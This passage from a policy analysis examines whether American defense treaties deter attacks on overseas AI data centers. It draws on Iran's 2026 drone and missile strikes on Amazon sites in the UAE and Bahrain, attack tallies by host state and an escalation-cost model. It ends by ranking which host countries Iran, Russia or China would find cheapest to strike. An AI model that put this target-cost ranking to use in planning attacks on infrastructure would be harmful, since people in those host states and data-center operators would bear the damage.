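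### Lasting damage and repeated attacks

Deniable methods may well be less effective than missiles. If they were equally effective, a treaty would be of little use to a data center. The Carnegie Endowment calls cyberattacks on civilian targets "largely inevitable and recoverable" and recommends putting more effort into resilience than into deterrence. After the NotPetya cyberattack, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, though the attack cost it up to $300 million. Replacing burned chips and power equipment takes much longer than restoring files.

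The earlier numbers can show what this means for an attacker. Suppose a missile strike brings an expected benefit of 80 units and uses weapons worth 5, while sabotage brings a benefit of 10 and costs 1. Suppose also that the host itself would do 10 units of damage once it knew who was responsible. The attacker's net gain would be:

| Method | Host with a treaty | Host with no promise |
|---|---|---|
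| Missile strike | 80 − 105 = −25 | 80 − 45 = 35 |
| Deniable sabotage | 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 | 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 |

The attacker would fire missiles at a host that no one had promised to defend, but would use sabotage against a host with a treaty. The treaty therefore spares the host the more destructive attack, even though it does almost nothing to deter sabotage. That protection is worth less if the attacker only wants a short interruption, for example to delay a rival's training run by a few months at a critical time.

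An attacker could try to make up for smaller damage by attacking repeatedly, but this would give investigators more evidence. If each attack has an independent 20 percent chance of attribution, the chance that investigators trace at least one is 67 percent after five attacks and 89 percent after ten. In practice the risk may rise faster, because one arrested recruit or one reused piece of malware can connect earlier incidents to the same state. Repeated attacks can also provoke a stronger response. One of the West Point cadets wanted to hold back from punishing Iran at first but take stronger action if similar attacks continued.

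Poland's experience supports only part of this objection. It took a year to blame Russia for the shopping center fire but about three days for the railway explosion. Two cases can't establish a trend, but Polish investigators had clearly learned what to look for. The punishment hardly changed, since Poland closed a Russian consulate each time. Repeated attacks seem to have raised a(m) but done little to raise r_p or C_p, and the treaty gap stays small if any of the three is low. After the railway explosion, Poland also assigned up to 10,000 soldiers to guard railways and other infrastructure, who can stop saboteurs even if no one proves who sent them.

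## What happened when Iran struck hosts with different promises in 2026?

Iran attacked data centers openly in 2026, with drones and missiles, and boasted of several of the strikes. The attacker was easy to identify, so the chance of attribution, a(m), was close to 1. A security promise should matter most when attribution is that likely, but the United States was already bombing Iran, so the promise could add much less deterrence.

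The war began on February 28, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and the Arab countries that host American forces. Pakistan brokered a ceasefire that took effect on April 8, and on June 17 Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding. The truce collapsed in July after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and fighting continued into September. By October, Iranian officials were describing what they would do if the war resumed.

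### The strikes on data centers

Both sides hit data centers, though Amazon confirmed only some of the reported strikes on its own sites.

| Date | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two Amazon sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed direct drone hits in the UAE and damage from a nearby drone strike in Bahrain |
| March 11 | A building of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, in Tehran | Several outlets reported it; they disagree about what the building was |
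| Late March | Amazon's operations in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed a disruption after drone activity |
| April 1 | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran claimed it; Bahrain confirmed a fire at an unnamed company after an Iranian attack |
| April 2 | Oracle in Dubai | Iran claimed it; Dubai denied it |
| April 6 | Sharif University's data center in Tehran | Iranian state media reported it |
| July 21 | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran claimed it; Amazon declined to comment |

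The first Amazon site caught fire in the UAE on March 1. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts the attack before sunrise, but Amazon's notice, as 404 Media quoted it, gives about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. RUSI dates the strikes on the second UAE site and the Bahrain site to March 1, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates both to March 2. 404 Media reports that customers began to lose service from two groups of UAE servers on March 1. According to The Stack, Amazon said that part of its Bahrain region went offline on Monday, March 2. Time zones may explain some of the conflict, since Seattle is 12 hours behind the UAE. The evidence best supports March 1 for the first UAE site, March 1 or 2 for the second, and March 2 for Bahrain.

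The evidence for the April 1 strike is fairly good. Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were putting out a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The next day, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls most of Iran's missiles, said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain. These accounts probably describe the same strike.

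The IRGC also said on April 2 that it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Dubai's government media office called this false. The denial is more believable, even though Dubai wanted to reassure investors, because only the IRGC's word supports the claim and the IRGC had strong reason to exaggerate.

Another reported date for the first attack on the Bahrain site, April 30, is almost certainly wrong. It comes from *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report that appeared in Egypt Independent. April 30 is the date of Amazon's last status update, which according to w.media concerned earlier damage in the UAE. The ceasefire was in force at the time, and ACLED, which records political violence around the world, lists no attacks on Bahrain's non-military infrastructure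 between April 9 and June 17 in *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026).

The IRGC claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the Bahrain site with cruise missiles on July 21. CNN reported the strike as fact and cited satellite images of extensive damage. But the site had already been hit in the spring, so the images don't show how much of the damage visible in August came from the July missiles.

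CNN counted at least five data centers that Iran and the United States had hit by early August. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (2026) reported that one of the five belonged to a Tehran bank. Three others were Amazon sites, and the fifth may be Sharif University's data center or a second Amazon building in Bahrain.

Iran threatened many more sites than it hit. In March it published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, and on March 31 it threatened American companies by name. W.media reports that Iran named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia and the Emirati firm G42, and then singled out the Stargate UAE campus. The campus isn't among the reported hits, although Iran fired at the air base nearby.

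### Iran's stated reasons

Iran presented its later strikes as responses to specific American or Israeli attacks. It said the April strike in Bahrain was retaliation for the "assassinations" of Iranians, and the July strike was retaliation for the American bombing of a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. It also accused Amazon of serving American military intelligence.

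Iran's intent in the March strikes is less clear. The IRGC called its April attack the first action against "espionage" companies, although Amazon's sites in the UAE had burned a month earlier, so the early strikes may not have been part of a planned campaign. RUSI nevertheless considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the UAE data centers, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones could easily hit a building that size. RUSI allows that a junior commander may have made the decision.

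RUSI suggests three motives: imposing economic costs, learning about or damaging military computing, and disrupting daily life. It doubts that Iran knew whether the buildings held any military workloads. Iran's later actions best support the economic motive. Hitting a Chinese company's site in the region, such as one of Alibaba's, would have hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. But a strike on Amazon could also put pressure on President Trump, because American technology companies drive much of the American stock market.

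American ownership therefore made the data centers more attractive targets, even if it might also have made American retaliation more likely. The Gulf states had increased this risk by choosing American technology over Chinese. According to CNN, their pledges of more than $2 trillion in AI-related investment with the United States came on condition that they give up equivalent Chinese technology. Responsible Statecraft calls the placement of data centers in the region an American "loyalty test".

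None of Iran's stated reasons mentions what the United States had promised the host. Each time, the trigger was something the United States or Israel had done to Iran. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to target American-linked data centers if the United States resumed its strikes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, he meant sites still under construction and predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929.

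Rezaei was reversing extended deterrence by threatening buildings in the host state to restrain its patron, the United States. A firmer American promise can't make such a host safe, because the danger comes from what the United States might do to Iran first.

Rezaei probably exaggerated. Stephen N R points out in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could do damage on that scale, and that the United States is expected to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. But the threat can influence American decisions if it makes another round of bombing look more expensive, even if Iran can't cause a depression.

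### The lasting damage

Amazon said the March strikes damaged its buildings and cut their power, and that water from firefighting caused more damage. Each Amazon cloud region has at least three *availability zones*, groups of data centers far enough apart that one accident shouldn't disable them all. Iran's drones disabled two zones in the UAE. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at Notre Dame, told the Associated Press that Amazon can lose one data center with little trouble, but that losing several could leave too little capacity for all the work. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that Amazon advised customers to move to other regions and that the early disruption was local and limited.

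The physical damage lasted much longer than that suggests. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some customers had permanently lost data, Tangermann reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026). Maersk, by comparison, rebuilt its computer network within ten days of the NotPetya cyberattack. A few drones thus caused the lasting harm that makes a physical attack worth its extra risk to an adversary.

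According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, the July strike had no effect on Amazon's services because the company had moved its customers long before. If V, the value of disabling the site, was close to zero in terms of lost computing, Iran must have valued the strike as a message and expected very little extra punishment for it.

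### Did the United States retaliate for these strikes?

CNN says the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's" data centers. That would be the clearest case of retaliation in kind, but the timing of the strikes CNN could be referring to and the known reasons for them don't support that account very well.

The most likely candidate is the attack on Bank Sepah on March 11, about ten days after the first strikes on Amazon. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls the building a digital security center, The Jerusalem Post calls it a data center, and Iran's Mehr news agency calls it an administrative building. The bank pays the salaries of Iran's military, and The Jerusalem Post reports that it was processing them when the missile hit. An apparent cyberattack had disrupted it and another state bank the day before. Geopolitical Monitor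 attributes the missile strike to the United States and Israel and describes it as part of a year-long campaign against Iran's banks. A planner who wanted to stop soldiers' pay would have chosen this building even without the strikes on Amazon.

The strike on Sharif University came on April 6, five days after the reported attack on Amazon in Bahrain. Israel had announced that it was attacking Iranian universities because the military used them. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the university's data center supported Iran's own AI platform, which would also make it a fitting target for retaliation. However, the attack damaged laboratories and a mosque too, so the data center may not have been the main target.

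American officials may have had Amazon in mind privately, but in public they drew a much clearer connection between attack and response when Iran hit American troops. After an Iranian attack on July 17 caused American casualties in Jordan, US Central Command said it had targeted the IRGC forces that launched it. An attacker could infer that the United States would tie specific retaliatory strikes to attacks on its soldiers, but would treat an attack on a company's servers as at most one of many reasons to retaliate.

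In response to the attack on Bank Sepah, Iran's military command said it would target economic and banking interests linked to the United States and Israel, and that its enemies had forced its hand, according to ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026). Iran had already hit Amazon, so its claim to have been forced was partly an excuse. Still, each side was adding to the kinds of civilian buildings it would hit, which is one way a strike on a data center can cause some further escalation even in wartime.

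Iran seems to have suffered little additional harm for striking Amazon. The United States was bombing Iran before the first drone reached an Amazon building, and it kept bombing for other reasons afterward. Nobody can know how much bombing Iran would have suffered if it had left Amazon alone. But Iran struck the company again in April and July, which it probably would not have done if it thought the earlier strikes had brought it much additional harm.

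### Did hosts with firmer promises fare better?

If treaty status protected hosts in this war, those with firmer promises should have suffered fewer attacks.

| Host | American promise | Missiles | Drones | Attacks on non-military infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Partner designation | 563 | 2,256 | 49 |
| Kuwait | Cooperation agreement and partner designation | 369 | 848 | 43 |
| Saudi Arabia | Defense agreement without an explicit promise to act | At least 104 | At least 916 | 27 |
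| Bahrain | Consultation agreement | At least 194 | At least 515 | 34 |
| Qatar | Executive assurance | At least 227 | At least 111 | 11 |
| Jordan | Partner designation | 166 | 125 | Not counted |
| Oman | Access agreements only | None reported | At least 19 | 8 |
| Turkey | Ratified defense treaty (NATO) | 4 | None reported | Not counted |

Most of the missile and drone figures run to April 9 and come from a tally by the Turkish news agency Anadolu in Global Village Space's *Iran targeted 7 Arab countries with 6,413 missiles, drones*. Jordan's split comes from Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states*, and Turkey's figure from Jalal, in *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*. The last column counts attacks, each of which may have involved several missiles or drones. Its data come from ACLED, run to July 30 and cover only the six Gulf states.

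The figures are rough because governments reported them during a war, and Bahrain published only what it intercepted. For Saudi Arabia, Long War Journal reports 680 missiles and drones, while Anadolu reports at least 1,020. For Qatar, Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says* gives 737 by early June, more than twice as many as the April counts. The higher number is probably a mistake, since Iran is very unlikely to have doubled its total during a ceasefire. Every count puts the UAE highest among the Arab hosts, and Oman has the lowest total in every count that includes it.

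Iran did not consistently strike hosts with stronger defense promises less. Qatar had the strongest American promise of any Arab host, yet only the UAE and Kuwait faced more missiles. Iran fired about two missiles for every drone at Qatar, but four drones for every missile at the UAE. Oman, which had no promise of defense, was hit least.

Qatar suffered far fewer attacks on civilian infrastructure than the UAE, 11 compared with 49. This comparison is the most favorable to the executive order, because the order mentions critical infrastructure. But Oman, which had no such order, suffered only eight.

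#### Qatar's order and Trump's threat

Qatar's order has no procedure for invoking it. The president is supposed to act after an armed attack, and the United States was attacking Iran throughout the war. Trump could have claimed to be keeping his promise to Qatar without doing anything differently. Because there was no clear way to tell whether he had kept it, the order's survival through the war is little evidence of its strength.

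Trump did make a specific threat on Qatar's behalf. On March 18, Israel bombed Iran's South Pars gas field, and Iran retaliated by hitting Qatar's gas facilities at Ras Laffan. Trump said Israel would leave the field alone, but that the United States would blow up the entire field if Iran attacked Qatar again.

This was a better wartime threat than the order because it named a punishment Iran had not yet suffered. A patron that has already started bombing can still make further escalation a consequence of striking the host if it holds back some punishment and says what would trigger it.

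Attacks on Qatar did fall. By March 18, Qatar had faced 203 missiles and 87 drones, or about 15 a day. Anadolu's totals imply about two a day over the next 22 days, a drop of 86 percent. Attacks on the UAE fell by 67 percent between the same two periods, from 107 a day to 35.

Trump's threat may explain the difference, but so may other factors. Attacks on Qatar had been falling since the first week, and Qatar stopped publishing full totals, so the later figure could be too low. Iran also shares the gas field with Qatar and had its own reasons to stop the exchange of attacks on gas plants. The threat was about gas, and the United States doesn't appear to have made a similar one over Amazon's data centers.

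### Turkey and Cyprus

Turkey is the only host in the table with a ratified defense treaty, and it shares a border with Iran. In March, NATO air defenses intercepted four missiles that Turkey said had come from Iran. Iran denied targeting Turkey. NATO condemned the launches and strengthened its missile defenses in Turkey but did not invoke Article 5. After the first interception, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had no sense that it would trigger Article 5, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said nobody was talking about invoking it.

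The difference between four missiles for Turkey and 563 for the UAE seems to be strong evidence that treaties deter attacks, though much depends on where the four were headed. If they strayed from another target, Iran never chose to attack Turkey, which would fit a successful deterrent. If Iran aimed them at Turkey, the treaty failed to prevent a few small attacks but may have discouraged a campaign.

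In either case, Iran's denials show that it saw some cost in being blamed for attacking Turkey, whereas the IRGC openly claimed strikes on the Gulf states. Things other than NATO membership could also create such a cost. According to Global Village Space, the IRGC denied firing any of the 141 missiles and drones that Gulf governments reported on the first day of the April ceasefire. None of those governments had a defense treaty with the United States. Iran seems to have denied attacks when it still had something to lose, which that day was the ceasefire.

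Turkey had other protection besides the treaty. It has one of NATO's largest armies, it could close a land border that Iran relied on for trade, and it was staying out of the war. A strike that brought Turkey in would have given Iran a new enemy on land even if no other ally had joined. The treaty could have brought in as many as 30 more countries, besides the United States, which was already fighting. Turkey's own position and the treaty both gave Iran reason to avoid bringing Turkey into the war, so this one case can't show how much each mattered.

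Hegseth's and Rutte's remarks probably made further small attacks less risky for Iran, because they indicated that an intercepted missile would not bring in the alliance. Three more missiles followed. The treaty's practical benefit for a data center in Turkey in 2026 was the interceptors, which reduced p. The allies could provide them without deciding whether an armed attack had taken place.

Cyprus is outside NATO, but Britain keeps two military bases there on land that is legally British. A drone hit one of them, RAF Akrotiri, at the start of March. Britain later said the drone had not come from Iran, and suspicion fell on Hezbollah, the Iran-backed movement in Lebanon. Jalal counts five drones sent toward Cyprus by April 7 and treats them as linked to Iran.

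The case shows how much a proxy can obscure responsibility for an attack, even one on a nuclear-armed NATO member's own base. Article 6 would probably cover British forces there, since the treaty area includes the Mediterranean. But the damage was slight and Iran's role was uncertain, so Britain had an easy reason not to ask for collective action. A drone launched from Lebanon on Iranian orders would have had much milder consequences for Iran than one launched from its own soil.

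### What else could explain the pattern

Distance from Iran explains very little of the difference in how many attacks each host faced. Turkey borders Iran and Oman lies just across the Strait of Hormuz, yet they faced the fewest attacks. Jordan, on the far side of Iraq, faced 291 missiles and drones. Kuwait's location did make it easier to hit, since some of the fire came from neighboring Iraq.

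American bases explain the missile strikes well. Iran's attacks on Jordan centered on Muwaffaq al Salti, an air base that hosts American and European forces, and in Qatar it repeatedly targeted Al Udeid, among other sites. In Kuwait it hit the runway of a base that houses American personnel, and in Bahrain it hit the US Fifth Fleet's support office. Even in Oman, Iranian drones targeted Duqm and Salalah, ports that American forces may use. This supports the earlier argument that bases can attract fire once a war has begun. But bases don't explain why the UAE faced so many drones, most of which Long War Journal links to a campaign against economic targets. They also don't explain the case of Turkey, where American forces are stationed at Incirlik.

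Mediation may have helped Oman and Qatar. Both carried messages between Iran and the United States, and ACLED thinks this reduced Iran's incentive to attack them. Mediation did not prevent attacks in March, when Oman suffered fires and deaths and Qatar faced hundreds of missiles.

The UAE provides the best test of whether relations with Iran matter, because its policy changed during the year. ACLED recorded 47 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the UAE before the April ceasefire, two from then until mid-June, and none from June 18 through the end of July. In the meantime, the UAE had restored flights and trade with Iran while keeping its ties to the United States and Israel. The American security promise to the UAE was the same in July as in March, so it can't explain the drop in attacks.

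Chance is a poor explanation for why none of Iran's 18 attacks after June 17 targeted the UAE. Before the ceasefire, the UAE suffered 31 percent of the attacks on Gulf infrastructure. If Iran had kept to the same proportions and each attack were independent, the probability that none of the 18 would target the UAE would be (1 − 0.31)¹⁸, or about one in 800. For Qatar, which suffered 7 percent of the earlier attacks, it would be about one in four. These figures are rough because attacks come in clusters, but they suggest that Iran stopped choosing the UAE, while Qatar could easily have escaped attack by luck.

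Kuwait and Bahrain, by contrast, remained hostile to Iran and attacked it in early July. They suffered 17 of the 18 strikes. ACLED's totals don't show how many of those came before the two countries attacked, so it isn't clear how far their attacks provoked the strikes and how far they were a response to them. Either way, the hosts themselves imposed a cost on Iran (r_h × C_h in the formula), and it wasn't enough to stop the strikes.

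Trade had not protected the UAE in March, even though the UAE had long been one of Iran's main trading partners. Iran may have responded to the UAE's renewed diplomacy rather than to the money. In October, Rezaei said the United States had valuable assets in the UAE that were "not yet" on Iran's target list (Verpeta, 2026, *Иран пригрозил уничтожить IT-объекты США в регионе при возобновлении ударов*). Iran had threatened Emirati sites in the spring, so he was describing a reprieve that he could withdraw.

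Air defenses affected the damage more than the choice of host did. By ACLED's count, defenders intercepted 18 of 27 attacks on Saudi infrastructure but only 9 of 49 in the UAE and 5 of 43 in Kuwait. The comparison is imperfect because successful attacks are easier to record than failed ones. Interceptor stocks also ran down. According to one American estimate in late March, Bahrain had used up to 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, and ACLED reports that the United States let some projectiles pass when they didn't threaten its own forces. A host that relies on a patron's air defenses could find that they protect the patron's own forces before a company's data center.

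The location of the data centers probably explains the strikes on them better than any promise does. Every confirmed hit on an American company's site was on Amazon, whose only cloud regions in the Middle East were in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain had an American promise to act, and Amazon had no region in Qatar, so the strikes don't allow a comparison between Amazon sites under strong and weak promises. Microsoft and Google have regions in Qatar, and both companies were on Iran's list of targets, but neither region is among the reported hits. This is slight evidence that the order protected Qatar, though Qatar's role as a mediator would explain it just as well.

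The war is the best single explanation of the timing. RUSI describes the March strikes as the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure, although American companies had run data centers in the Gulf for years under much the same promises. Attacks nearly stopped everywhere when the fighting paused. ACLED recorded 150 attacks on Gulf infrastructure in the 40 days before the April ceasefire and four in the next 70 days. No Gulf host gained or lost an American promise that would explain the drop. While the truce held, new attacks risked retaliation that Iran was no longer suffering.

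## Which hosts would an adversary judge cheapest to strike?

Iran's 2026 strikes fell mostly on host states near its coast, but Russia and China could choose among many more. In peacetime, an adversary would probably expect the mildest retaliation for an open strike on Malaysia or the UAE, and the harshest for one on Norway, Britain, Japan or South Korea. War changes this order in ways that depend on the attacker.

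### The main hosts

No good public count exists of American AI computing in each host state. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses satellite images and permits to track 99 of the world's largest AI data centers, but most are in the United States. The few abroad include two in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing in early December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent.

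*Data Centre Atlas* (2026), by the property consultancy Knight Frank, is the most useful source for comparing hosts. It measures data centers by the power their computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW), and mostly covers single cities. It includes ordinary cloud and corporate data centers as well as AI ones. Its global figures imply that AI accounts for about 8 of some 62 gigawatts (GW), or roughly an eighth. That share may be too low, since the 99 sites Epoch AI lists have 15.7 GW alone.

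| Host | Existing capacity | Planned capacity | American promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 404 MW | 1,958 MW | Partner designation |
| Saudi Arabia | 149 MW in Riyadh and Dammam | 2,961 MW | Defense agreement without an explicit promise to act |
| Qatar | 47 MW | 56 MW | Executive assurance |
| Norway | No comparable figure | At least 470 MW at two sites | Ratified treaty (NATO) |
| Britain | 1,467 MW in London | 5,694 MW | Ratified treaty (NATO) |
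| Japan | 1,473 MW in Tokyo | 3,368 MW | Ratified treaty |
| South Korea | 738 MW in Seoul | 1,217 MW | Ratified treaty |
| India | 925 MW in Mumbai and Hyderabad | 7,258 MW | Partner designation |
| Malaysia | 1,110 MW in Johor | 8,542 MW | None |
| Brazil | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Ratified treaty (the Rio Treaty) and partner designation |

All the capacities except Norway's come from Knight Frank. For Norway, *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet* (Viseth, 2026) gives 230 MW for a site near Narvik, in the far north, and 240 MW for the first stage of a Google data center at Skien. OpenAI is the customer at Narvik, where builders have contracts for the first 100 MW and plan to finish it in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). Computer Weekly reports an industry estimate that Brazil could power 4.5 GW of data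 centers without much new generation, but this is potential rather than built capacity.

Brazil is a party to the Rio Treaty of 1947, in which the United States and many Latin American countries agreed to treat an armed attack on one American state as an attack on them all. But no member has to use force without its own consent. When Argentina appealed to the treaty during the Falklands War in 1982, the United States sided with Britain. An adversary would probably take the Rio Treaty much less seriously than NATO's treaty.

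Total capacity can be a poor guide to AI computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that South Korea had no major publicly known AI cluster in operation, even though Seoul has 738 MW of data center capacity. Korean companies run 627 MW of that, but Amazon and the Korean conglomerate SK plan a 1 GW AI data center in Ulsan. The UAE's total may include the Amazon buildings that Iran disabled in March. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives a national total of 467 MW for early 2023. That is three times Knight Frank's total for Riyadh and Dammam, but the early date makes the two hard to compare.

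Data center growth is shifting toward hosts with weaker promises. By Knight Frank's figures, London, Tokyo and Seoul have 3,678 MW of capacity today, compared with 2,588 MW in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia, none of which has an American promise to act. The second group has 20,719 MW planned, compared with 10,279 MW in the first. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the difference is large. One cause is a shortage of power in the older markets. A new grid connection can take more than ten years in parts of west London and up to ten in central Tokyo.

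Recent construction fits this pattern. Malaysia's data center capacity grew by 132 percent in two years, according to research by the property firm Savills cited in ITPro's *Data center markets are booming in these EMEA countries*. S&P Global (2026) counts 16 public cloud regions in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, up from seven in 2021. ORF America's *Behind the Billions* reports that Google is investing $15 billion in a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. In Britain, by contrast, *Microsoft trekker seg ut av stor Nscale-avtale* (Røise, 2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 as the main customer of a repeatedly delayed data center.

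Saudi Arabia kept building during the war. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the state-owned AI company Humain and its partner DataVolt had begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea. In October, Humain announced another 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

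#### The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus

The UAE originally planned to put 5 GW of AI computing on a single campus in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. By December 8, 2026, builders had finished two buildings for its first 200 MW. The site was then entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developer was also about to deliver a separate 100 MW data center in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai.

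The redesign that followed Iran's attacks would mainly disperse the other 4 GW. The Straits Times reported that people briefed on the plans told Reuters the first phase would go ahead with some added protection. The part nearest completion therefore stays in one place, close to Al Dhafra Air Base. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a purported map of the site's location.

Officials are considering mountain sites in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, for the most sensitive data. A site in Ras Al Khaimah would gain rock cover but have less warning of an attack, because the emirate is much closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Dispersing the sites would also force the UAE to spread a limited supply of interceptors over more places.

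### Three cases with invented numbers

The escalation-cost formula shows when a host's treaty status matters most. Suppose American retaliation would do 100 units of damage (C_p = 100), leaving aside anything the host would do itself. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Case | NATO host | Qatar | Host with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open missile strike in peacetime (a = 1) | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
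| Cyberattack in peacetime (a = 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 5 | 0.5 × 0.08 × 100 = 4 | 0.5 × 0.05 × 100 = 2.5 |
| Missile strike by an attacker already at war with the United States | 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, treaty status could easily decide which host an attacker chooses. If the strike were worth 50 units to the attacker and the missiles cost 5, the attacker would gain by hitting Qatar or the host with no promise, but not the NATO host. If the strike were worth only 40, the attacker would gain only by hitting the host with no promise.

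The cyberattack is different because the treaty adds only 2.5 units to its cost, and a difference in attribution could outweigh that. If investigators had an 80 percent chance of tracing an attack on the host with no promise, but only a 30 percent chance in the NATO host, the attack would cost 4 units in the first and 3 in the NATO host, making the NATO host the cheaper target. An attacker would probably choose the site that was easiest to break into.

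In the wartime case, the attacker already expects, with 90 percent probability, that the United States will do the full 100 units of damage. The strike raises that probability to 95 percent, which adds 5 units of expected damage whichever host is struck, so Qatar's executive order makes no difference. Striking the NATO host adds more expected damage because other allies that have stayed out of the war have a 50 percent chance of joining it, and would do 60 units of damage if they did. This result depends heavily on that 50 percent. If the chance were only 10 percent, the NATO host's total would fall from 35 units to 11.

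### The ranking for Iran, Russia and China

The following ranking assumes that the data center is equally valuable to the attacker in every host state and that the attacker strikes openly with drones or missiles. It covers retaliation by the United States, other allies and the host, including lost trade. It does not account for whether the attacker's weapons could reach the target. Iran, for example, would struggle to hit Osaka or São Paulo.

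| Attacker and situation | Cheapest | In between | Costliest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, in peacetime | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | Qatar, India, Brazil | Japan, South Korea, Norway, Britain | Fairly high |
| Iran, at war with the United States | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Brazil | Japan, South Korea | India, Norway, Britain | Moderate |
| Russia, in peacetime | Malaysia | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India, Brazil | Japan, South Korea, Norway, Britain | High for the costliest, low for the rest |
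| Russia, at war with NATO | Norway, Britain | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia, Brazil | Japan, South Korea, India | Low |
| China, in peacetime | Malaysia, UAE | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India, Brazil | Japan, South Korea, Norway, Britain | Moderate |
| China, at war with the United States over Taiwan | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Brazil | Malaysia, Japan, South Korea | India, Norway, Britain | Low |

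Of the hosts Iran can easily reach, the UAE is probably the least risky to strike in peacetime. Saudi Arabia may be slightly riskier because of its pact with Turkey and Pakistan, but the two are nearly tied. Qatar is riskier because of Trump's order, although the gap may have narrowed because, after the 2026 war, Iran has reason to expect American bombing if it attacks any Gulf host. In another war with the United States, Qatar would become about as risky to strike as its neighbors, while Norway and Britain would remain much riskier because most of NATO would still be outside the war.

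Russia has a different problem in peacetime, because several of the hosts without an American defense treaty are its partners. India buys Russian oil and weapons, Saudi Arabia coordinates oil production with Russia, and the UAE has been an important channel for Russian trade under Western sanctions. Russia would risk these relationships by bombing data centers in those countries, while its relationship with Malaysia matters less to it.

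If Russia and NATO were at war, Norway and Britain would go from being among the riskiest hosts to strike to being among the least risky. Their allies would already be fighting, and retaliation for one more strike would add little to the damage Russia was suffering. Britain's nuclear weapons would still deter the worst attacks, though probably not a conventional strike on a data center. Japan, South Korea and India, if still neutral, would become the riskiest hosts to strike, because each has strong forces that could open a new front or help NATO. Confidence in this assessment is low because no war between great nuclear powers has tested it.

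In peacetime, China's ranking of the hosts would mostly follow the strength of American defense promises, with some adjustment for trade. China would have more to lose by striking Saudi Arabia, for example, because it is one of China's largest oil suppliers and now has a defense pact with Pakistan, China's close partner. China would again risk the most by striking the four hosts with the firmest treaties.

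The ranking for a war over Taiwan assumes that Japan and South Korea have so far stayed out. China would have much less to lose by striking either country once it had joined. It would have more to lose by striking Malaysia than the Gulf hosts, because Malaysia could open airfields near the South China Sea to American forces. It would still have a lot to lose by striking Norway or Britain, because a missile on either would probably bring NATO's European members into a war they might otherwise stay out of. Distant hosts would also be hard to strike safely, since a long-range missile flying toward Europe could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

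The ranking's placement of Japan, South Korea, Norway and Britain in peacetime is its most reliable part. It fits the evidence that defense pacts have been associated with fewer disputes since 1945, and the United States has strong interests in all four countries. The order within each group is much less certain.

### Why an adversary might not choose the cheapest host

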